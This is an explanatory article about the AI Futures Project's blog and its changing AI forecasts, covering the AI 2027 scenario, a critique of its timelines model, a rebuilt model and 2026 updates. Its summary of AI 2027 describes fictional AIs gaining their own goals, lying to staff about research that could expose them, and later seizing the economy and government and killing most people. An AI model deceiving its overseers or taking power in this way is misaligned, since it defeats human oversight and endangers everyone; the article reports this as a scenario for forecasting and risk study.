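# The AI Futures Project blog and its changing AI forecasts, 2025 to 2026

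## The blog, its authors and the forecasts it began with

The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit that forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop and what effects it will have. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI surpasses the best humans at every mental task before the end of 2027. The group also has a Substack blog, where its researchers update their forecasts, explain the models behind them, compare the scenario with actual events, reply to critics and propose policy.

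Daniel Kokotajlo leads the group. According to Wikipedia's *AI Futures Project*, he founded it in Berkeley, California, in October 2024, the year he resigned from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he had worked on governance and scenario planning. He wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work people can do). He also refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put millions of dollars of his equity at risk, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that later interviewed him. The group's work reflects this history. One of the blog's first posts was his case against training AGI in secret, and much of the scenario depends on how little the public knows about a company's best AI.

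Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, does much of the work of forecasting dates. Thomas Larsen came from AI policy advocacy and safety research, and Romeo Dean forecasts the production and use of AI chips. These four wrote the content of the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, then rewrote it as a story people would want to read. In spring 2025 he told his blog's readers that he would move most of his AI writing to the group's blog for a while, and he wrote several of its early posts. Brendan Halstead has co-written the main forecast updates since December 2025, and newer contributors such as Alex Kastner, Miles Kodama and Joshua Turner have written or co-written other posts.

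The blog has used two addresses, blog.ai-futures.org and later blog.aifutures.org, which both lead to the same publication. Its subscribe page showed over 29,000 subscribers in November 2026. The scenario's website had roughly a million visitors in the first few weeks.

### What happens in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that bets on using AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model. In March OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human, in August one that outdoes the best human AI researchers, and by December a superintelligence. Along the way the AIs acquire goals of their own and lie to the staff about research that might expose them. News of this leaks, and a committee of company leaders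 and officials has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending OpenBrain carries on, the AIs take over running the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain goes back to a type of AI whose reasoning humans can read, and it builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, which happens to use its power fairly well.

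The authors did not expect events to go exactly like this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland said they aimed for the most plausible story they could tell at that level of detail, knowing that many of the details were individually unlikely. He recalled giving the specific goals the AIs end up with perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The happier ending also depends on luck. The team tried to write one in which humanity had years to make its AIs safe, but could not find a political situation that would allow this and seemed realistic enough.

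### Milestones and measures

The forecasts hang on a few milestones, which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out as follows.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the scenario | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the coding of the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages | August 2027 | 25x |
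| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000x |

Under the full definition, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. From December 2025 the blog mostly uses a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder (AC), an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The later posts also use SAR more loosely, to mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without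 AI. For AGI, the blog's charts use "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last column of the table gives the AI R&D progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out the gains from using more computers, which the authors estimated supplied about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The multiplier also differs greatly from the speed-up in coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder might make writing code a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, because someone has to choose the experiments and then wait for them to run. On the blog, "research taste" means skill at choosing experiments and learning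 from them.

Uplift is the more general word for the factor by which AI help speeds up some kind of work. A programmer with a coding uplift of 2x does two days' coding in one. The blog came to rely on this measure in 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead are much less uncertain about what coding uplift would correspond to an automated coder than about what time horizon would.

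The time horizon is a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. Its researchers collect tasks, record how long each takes a skilled human, and find the task length at which an AI succeeds at a given rate. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. METR found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024. Later versions of the blog's models tie this trend to effective compute rather than simply extending it by date. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upward for better algorithms and data.

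Takeoff is the period from automated coding or automated research to superintelligence, and its length matters as much as its starting date. To estimate it, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guessed how long human researchers would need with no help from AI and no additional computers. They estimated about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher), 19 years from there to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 to artificial superintelligence. They then calculated how long each step would take with AIs doing the research, at speeds that rise from one milestone to the next. Even at a constant 250 times the human pace, the 95 years of work would take less than five months.

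The resulting median was about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. It rests on very uncertain guesses, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years for that 95-year step. Even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the authors' median forecast for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in their story.

### What the authors believed in April 2025

Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, had been 2027 since late 2022. He and Lifland began the first draft of the scenario in January 2024 with that date in mind. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo thought at the time that AIs were already very good at most things except long projects, where they have to plan, notice their own mistakes and recover, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such work might be enough.

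In February 2025, he moved his median to 2028. He said this was mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing about the gap between scoring high on a test and doing real research. The team did not change the scenario's dates. Lifland said that shifting its events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, and that the whole team still saw 2027 as at least close to the single most likely year.

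*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents two versions of a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. One gave Lifland a median of 2027, and the more detailed one, which a critic soon disputed at length, gave December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. He put the superhuman coder later than the model did because the model might be flawed or incomplete, and because other ways of approaching the question gave later dates. Jurkovic's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, and professional forecasters at FutureSearch, asked for an independent view, gave 2033. The scenario's authors had medians for this milestone from 2028 to 2030, and their modes, the single most likely years, were 2027 or 2028.

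A mode can fall years before a median when a forecast has a long tail on one side. Forecasts of AGI usually do, since it cannot arrive in the past but could easily take decades. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives these (invented) chances for the year of its arrival:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 28% | 20% |
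| Running total | 8% | 24% | 36% | 45% | 52% | 80% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030. This forecaster could honestly write a story set in 2027 and still give only a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of that year. Lifland's actual forecast for the superhuman coder was skewed in the same way. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2026 to some time after 2050.

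The title *AI 2027* could name only one year, and many readers took it for a confident prediction. When the group published longer forecasts at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reasonably objects to this. Kokotajlo's AGI median of December 2030 is about three and a half years later than the middle of 2027, but only about two and a half years later than his own earlier median.

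The authors were partly responsible for the confusion, and they concede that they had not shown their old medians very prominently. In the April 2025 text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the range of medians appears in an explanatory box about the superhuman coder. Elsewhere, the same text describes AI's progress from capable research engineer to superhuman at everything, all within 2027, as "roughly our median guess". That phrase referred to the pace of events, with a margin of five times faster or slower, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of the date. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

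### The tabletop exercises

Much of what governments and companies do in the scenario is not based on trend lines. To write those parts, the authors started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, partly by running role-playing games called tabletop exercises. They credit about 25 of these exercises in the foreword and "more than a dozen" on their *About Us* page, where they also say they have run over 30 in total.

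A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Participants play the parties to the crisis, such as the company, the governments and the AI itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who played the AI, describes the format in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each round lasts half an hour and represents a few months, during which the AI grows steadily more capable. Adler began by rolling dice to determine how far the AI shared its makers' goals.

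The authors chose that opening because they regard it as the last point in their story that comes close to a robust prediction. They thought governments were unlikely to step in before then, and AI companies were unlikely to become secure enough to keep China out. After that point, they think, governments start to consider extreme moves, and the sessions diverge. Most end with somebody building superintelligence. Sometimes the governments pay too little attention and power passes to the company. Cyberattacks happen in every session, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a world war happens in a few.

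These outcomes should not be read as probabilities, because the sessions share a starting point and a set of designers, and the players are mostly people with a professional interest in AI who agreed to spend an afternoon playing. The game also cannot help predict when a superhuman coder will arrive, since every session assumes one in April 2027. From there, superintelligence is a short step if the rules let the AI improve with each round. The exercise is also partly circular, because earlier sessions informed the scenario that now supplies the opening position. Adler adds that he is not a superintelligence, and that his plans were probably all worse than those a real one would devise.

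A game is more useful for finding out what people might do to each other. One player represents China and wants to win. The game can produce a move that a writer working alone would have missed, or show that a sensible-looking plan fails once another player has a reason to sabotage it. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a program that has run hundreds of simulations of crises over advanced AI, similarly aims to help officials and executives anticipate risks and test strategies. The AI Futures Project makes the similarly modest claim that its own exercise has helped the authors and many of the players think about how the arrival of AGI might go.

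## Titotal's critique and the rebuilt model, June 2025 to January 2026

The April 2025 forecasts came partly from a computer model that predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive. Within nine months its authors had corrected the model, partly in response to an outside critic, and then replaced it.

### The 2025 model

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend. Lifland and Jurkovic started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and assumed that it would at first double every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about seven months and the faster doublings since 2024. They then guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but chose ten years for METR's own tasks.

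Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take the same time (exponential growth), a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before ("superexponential" growth), and a 10% chance that the doublings would get slower. The model adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough. It then shortens the whole wait, on the assumption that AI will already be speeding up research.

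The more detailed method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that METR built. The best AI scored about 0.6 on it in early 2025, and the forecast treats the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly the best human score. An AI could reach that score and still be unable to do an engineer's job, so the forecast lists the missing abilities and estimates how long each would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's medians were 18 months for handling month-long tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 1.4 for handling several connected projects, 1.7 for a company's specialised work, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. Together these "gaps" add up to about three and a half years, before counting any speedup from AI.

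### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, worked through the forecast's text and code and published a critique almost as long as the forecast. titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve.

Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The doublings last 5 months, then 4.5, then 4.05 and so on. If *t* is the length of the first doubling and *d* is the ratio of each doubling to the last, infinitely many doublings take

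*t* + *td* + *td*² + … = *t* / (1 − *d*) = 5 / 0.1 = 50 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so the date is the same whether the AI starts with 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones. With the forecast's actual figure of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028.

The same arithmetic gives the time needed to reach each author's threshold, counting 2,000 working hours to a year and leaving out any speed-up from AI:

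| Starting from 15 minutes | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| To 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| To 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| To an infinite horizon | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve it takes only eight months longer to reach. The choice of curve therefore matters much more than the choice of threshold. The assumed help from AI also matters a great deal. Lifland's 37 months, plus four for cost and speed, come to about 41 months of progress at the 2024 pace, yet with these settings the model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, only 22 months after the starting date.

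Titotal reported that a Reddit user had rerun the simulation starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), published that December, answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI must be at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. This holds in the example above. Ten doublings below 15 minutes is a horizon of about one second, where a doubling would take 14 months instead of 5. The horizon would then take about 143 months to become infinite, and the last 50 of those months would be exactly as before.

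That answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends almost entirely on the doubling time and the 10% reduction. If the reduction is 5%, the 45 months become 90. The April model treated the 10% as certain, with no particular reason given for the number. Lifland had added uncertainty about it in a May revision, which became public in June.

### Was there a reason to expect this curve?

Titotal thought the forecast's arguments for superexponential growth were weak. One relied on companies releasing their models sooner after training than they used to. Titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland withdrew the argument. Another relied on the faster doublings since 2024, but a handful of data points could equally reflect a one-time jump or a new, steady rate. To illustrate this, titotal fitted two curves almost equally well to METR's 11 measurements.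 One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the recent data were weak evidence and that their thinking had been underdeveloped. But they concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%, mainly because time horizons measure AIs against humans. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length therefore has an infinite horizon, and a trend can reach infinity in finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. They also argued that very long tasks all require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once.

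The argument from infinity is a good one if such an AI is coming, but it does not settle when the curve should start to bend, because growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland's intuition, from experience with coding projects, was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. To test this, he estimated how hard successive doublings would be, then checked what his estimates implied for the formula. They suggested that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons, where AIs were in 2025. He kept it because he could not find a better one that was equally simple.

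### Errors in the code and the graph

Titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. For 2022 it gave an AI research speed of about 0.6 times the normal rate, which would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers down. By Jurkovic's own estimate, the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

Lifland found a bug behind this. In the model, the speed-up rises from 1.1x at the start to 8.5x at the superhuman coder, and for the halfway point the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06x. He had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part above 1, the extra speed that AI provides, which gives 1.87x. Correcting this moved the median forecast for the superhuman coder nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better, although Lifland and Kokotajlo admit this was partly luck, since they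 had not tested the fit before publishing.

The write-up of the RE-Bench method included a curve fitted to past scores and extended to a saturation date in 2026, but the simulation did not use it. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal first accused the authors of hiding this, but withdrew the charge after finding the ranges in a table. The authors defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement but agreed that they had explained it badly. They also basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, and put this down partly to lack of time.

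The forecast's best-known graph, which showed METR's measurements on a line rising to a superhuman coder, was not generated by the model. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. Alexander and Kokotajlo had both pointed to versions of this graph when new AIs' results fell near the line. The forecasters apologised, and later found another bug in the code that drew it. They noted that the line rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model, so a correct graph would have made the new results look like stronger evidence for early dates. That may be true, but anyone who had judged the model by how well the line fitted was relying on a line the model had not produced.

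### What the authors conceded

The authors paid titotal $500 under a program that rewards people for finding mistakes, and another $500 to a second critic, Peter Johnson. In their first reply, in June, they said the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median. They later edited the reply to say that a significant move was plausible. Under Lifland's settings, all the corrections together, including a few of their own, moved the time-horizon method's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

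The critique exposed real flaws in the April model, but 2027 remained a serious possibility in the corrected one. Titotal's wider complaint was that people were making life decisions based on a shoddy toy model presented as rigorous research. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid such decisions. Someone choosing whether to start law school is betting on the next few decades, whether or not they put a number on it, and he would rather combine a flawed model with intuition than use intuition alone. An outside assessment, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of titotal's post but found its demand that every curve match past data excessive in places. Titotal made the stronger case on presentation. The forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which would have helped readers in April.

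### The AI Futures Model

On December 30, 2025, the group announced a replacement that covers both timelines and takeoff. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes three stages that share the same equations, but different factors matter most in each.

The model still uses METR's trend to predict when the automated coder will arrive. A forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute an AI would need to reach it. The trend can slow if companies run short of chips, money, energy or researchers, and it can accelerate as AI speeds up research or if successive doublings get easier.

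**Automating research taste.** The next stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human's. Its length depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much unlimited coding help speeds up research when experiments still have to wait for computer time.

**The feedback loop to superintelligence.** An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which helps it build an AI with better taste still. Working against this, good ideas become harder to find. The model compares the time needed for each doubling of research speed with the time needed for the previous one, when taste is the only thing improving. A ratio below 1 means that progress keeps accelerating without more computers or better coding. The AI 2027 takeoff model had a ratio of about 0.7. Lifland's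 median settings in the new one give

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2,

where 0.315 represents how quickly ideas get harder to find and 0.248 how quickly taste improves. Each doubling then takes 20% longer than the last. The uncertainty is large, and 38% of simulations still have a ratio below 1. Superintelligence can also arrive without this kind of acceleration, because the model lets companies keep adding computers. Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year. He raised this to 30%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

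Some of the inputs are measurements, including METR's time horizons and the past growth of computing power. The authors infer how fast taste improves partly from how quickly AIs have passed through the human range on other measures. They have to guess the time horizon that corresponds to an automated coder, and Kokotajlo was unsure whether one month would be enough or it would take a hundred years. They also have to judge how much easier each doubling gets, for which Lifland's median is now 8% instead of 10%.

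The new model meets several of titotal's objections. It drops RE-Bench, accounts for diminishing returns to research and comes with a full explanation and a website where anyone can change the settings. But it is more complicated than its predecessor, which titotal had already criticized for having too many parameters for so few data points. It also keeps the same disputed superexponential formula, which still has a large effect on the forecast. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching to a plain exponential delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If horizons keep doubling about every four months, as they had recently, the automated coder arrives in 2030 even with the exponential.

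### Why the dates moved later

To compare the two models, the authors set every parameter to Lifland's median and asked when a superhuman coder would arrive. The old time-horizon method gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031, between three and five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

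| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Research progress depends on computers for experiments as well as on labour | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The first delay has two causes. The new model accounts for the easier discoveries running out sooner when researchers work faster, whereas the old one assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. The new model also assumes that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the bug Lifland had found in the old code, and the rest from a more cautious view of how the speed-up grows on the way to a superhuman coder.

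Only about 0.6 of the five years came from measured 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old settings implied. Most of the rest came from the authors revising their view of how AI research works. Someone who trusted the old model in April could therefore have been badly wrong about the date even if nothing surprising had happened in the world.

Lifland's settings for the new model put the automated coder, the weaker milestone, in late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 in the December post because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the late-2029 median that his settings gave, although it clashed with his sense that events would follow the scenario only a year or two late. He thought his intuition was probably wrong, but he had private information that pointed to somewhat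 earlier dates, and he expected to revise his forecast within a few months.

### How far the authors changed their minds

A clarification that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 separates the authors' beliefs from the model's output. The beliefs had moved much less:

| | April 2025 | December 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, superhuman coder (Lifland's median settings) | January 2027 | December 2031 |
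| Lifland, full coding automation | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, full coding automation | 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |

The coding rows slightly understate the change because the earlier figures are for the superhuman coder and the later ones are for the automated coder, an easier milestone. Lifland's own forecast had moved less than the model's because his April date already allowed for mistakes in the old model, which did turn out to have some.

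Lifland and Kokotajlo also changed their AGI forecasts at different times. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, after the corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November, after seeing early results from the new model. Kokotajlo had moved his to the end of 2029 by August, after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In November he said "around 2030", and that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Most of his change therefore came before the new model appeared.

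Newspapers missed much of this. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror mixed up modes and medians, and treated the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's settings. The Guardian, the Mirror and the business magazine Inc also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. Even in the scenario, the world does not end then, and only one of the two endings is fatal.

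The group changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and wrote to each publication. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project post, only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

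## Grading AI 2027 and the return to earlier dates, February to November 2026

In December 2025 the authors had moved their forecasts later, mainly because they had rebuilt their model. During 2026 they compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events, found new ways to estimate when AI would take over coding, and moved their dates earlier three times.

### How fast events were moving

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) converts each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 into a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The increase took about six months instead of the scenario's two or three, which the paper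 grades as a pace of 0.44.

Averaging across categories of prediction, the authors found that progress was between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, which they rounded to 65%. Averaging individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors trusted these figures less because subjects with more predictions count for more in them.

The pace of progress can also be used to estimate dates. In this calculation, the scenario takes 21 months, from April 2025 to the start of 2027, to reach full automation of coding. At 65% of that speed, it would take 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The superintelligence date is less certain because it assumes that a pace measured before the takeoff would also hold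 during it.

AI 2027 was clearly close on revenue. It predicted that OpenAI would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also described mid-2025 assistants that could order a meal but that few people used much, and ChatGPT agent closely matched that description. The scenario was far off on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems. It had AI rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the expected pace when compared with a typical run of the authors' old model at the scenario's speed, and at 0.66 times when compared with the faulty graph they had published.

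The authors graded AI's speed-up of AI research at only 17% of the predicted pace. A critic argued that this mattered more than the 65% average, since the whole story depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the main change was in their estimate of the starting point. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they had believed in April 2025 that AI was already speeding up research 1.2x and had expected 1.5x by the end of the year, but now think the true figures were 1.0x and 1.25x. The speed-up has then grown by only 0.05 from the old starting point, which is 17% of the expected 0.3, but by 0.25 from the new one, which is nearly as much as expected.

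So 17% did not mean that progress had almost stopped. But a 1.25x speed-up still produces less extra research than a 1.5x speed-up, whatever the starting point, and in August the authors agreed that events were behind schedule in this respect.

By then, AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Newer data raised the figure, and a change in the grading method may have raised it too. The new grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed SWE-bench prediction. It also dropped compute predictions for late 2025, although most of those had been on pace.

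The largest error found in August was in the forecast of public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds. The survey the authors had chosen to measure it showed no increase, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether the survey was a poor measure. They also counted most of the scenario's "China Wakes Up" section, set in mid-2026, as a miss. In it, the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and rushes to acquire computing power, but the authors had seen no sign of either. The same section puts the best Chinese AI about six months behind the best American one, close to the measured gap of about seven months.

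### April: faster time horizons

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030; his December figure had been slightly later than early 2032.

METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and newly tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024. The authors had assumed that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now chose 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years of human work to one. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate.

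The authors saw a bigger shift outside the tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Their median forecasts for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts them at roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

### August: forecasting from uplift and revenue

The time-horizon method still depended on a threshold that nobody could measure. In August the AI Futures Project added two methods that avoid this problem, and each forecaster chose how to weight the three.

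They gave the most weight to coding uplift. Since 1x means no help at all, the method tracks the amount above 1 and, in its simplest form, assumes that this amount doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

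log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The threshold matters much less than it did with time horizons. Using the full model's figure for an automated coder, 32x, would add only three and a half months.

But current uplift is uncertain. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. Under the simple method, uplift reaches 20x in spring 2030 if it starts at 1.04x, and in September 2027 if it starts at 4x. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys suggested about 3.5 months, after a correction for an unusually capable model, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

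The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on this scale. The authors extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

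All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. It is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for every method, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their final forecasts for the automated coder, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, still differed widely:

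| | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple calculation gives. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding tasks, and AI's help with research changes how fast effective compute grows. He then subtracted another month because, at a pace of 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland and Halstead moved the model's dates later, Lifland for the same reasons as in December. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

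The authors' supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some of the authors had been assuming no such slowdown. From August, all their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible.

### November: METR's report on Anthropic

Less than three months later, the authors changed their forecasts again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup near 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them.

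The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from these figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits using the 80% as an exponent, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8x.

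Speeding up overall progress by 1.7x requires speeding up researchers by far more than 1.7x, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. If better algorithms normally supply half of all progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. In a simple model where labour and computers for experiments matter equally, tripling research output with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimated a labour uplift of perhaps 10x.

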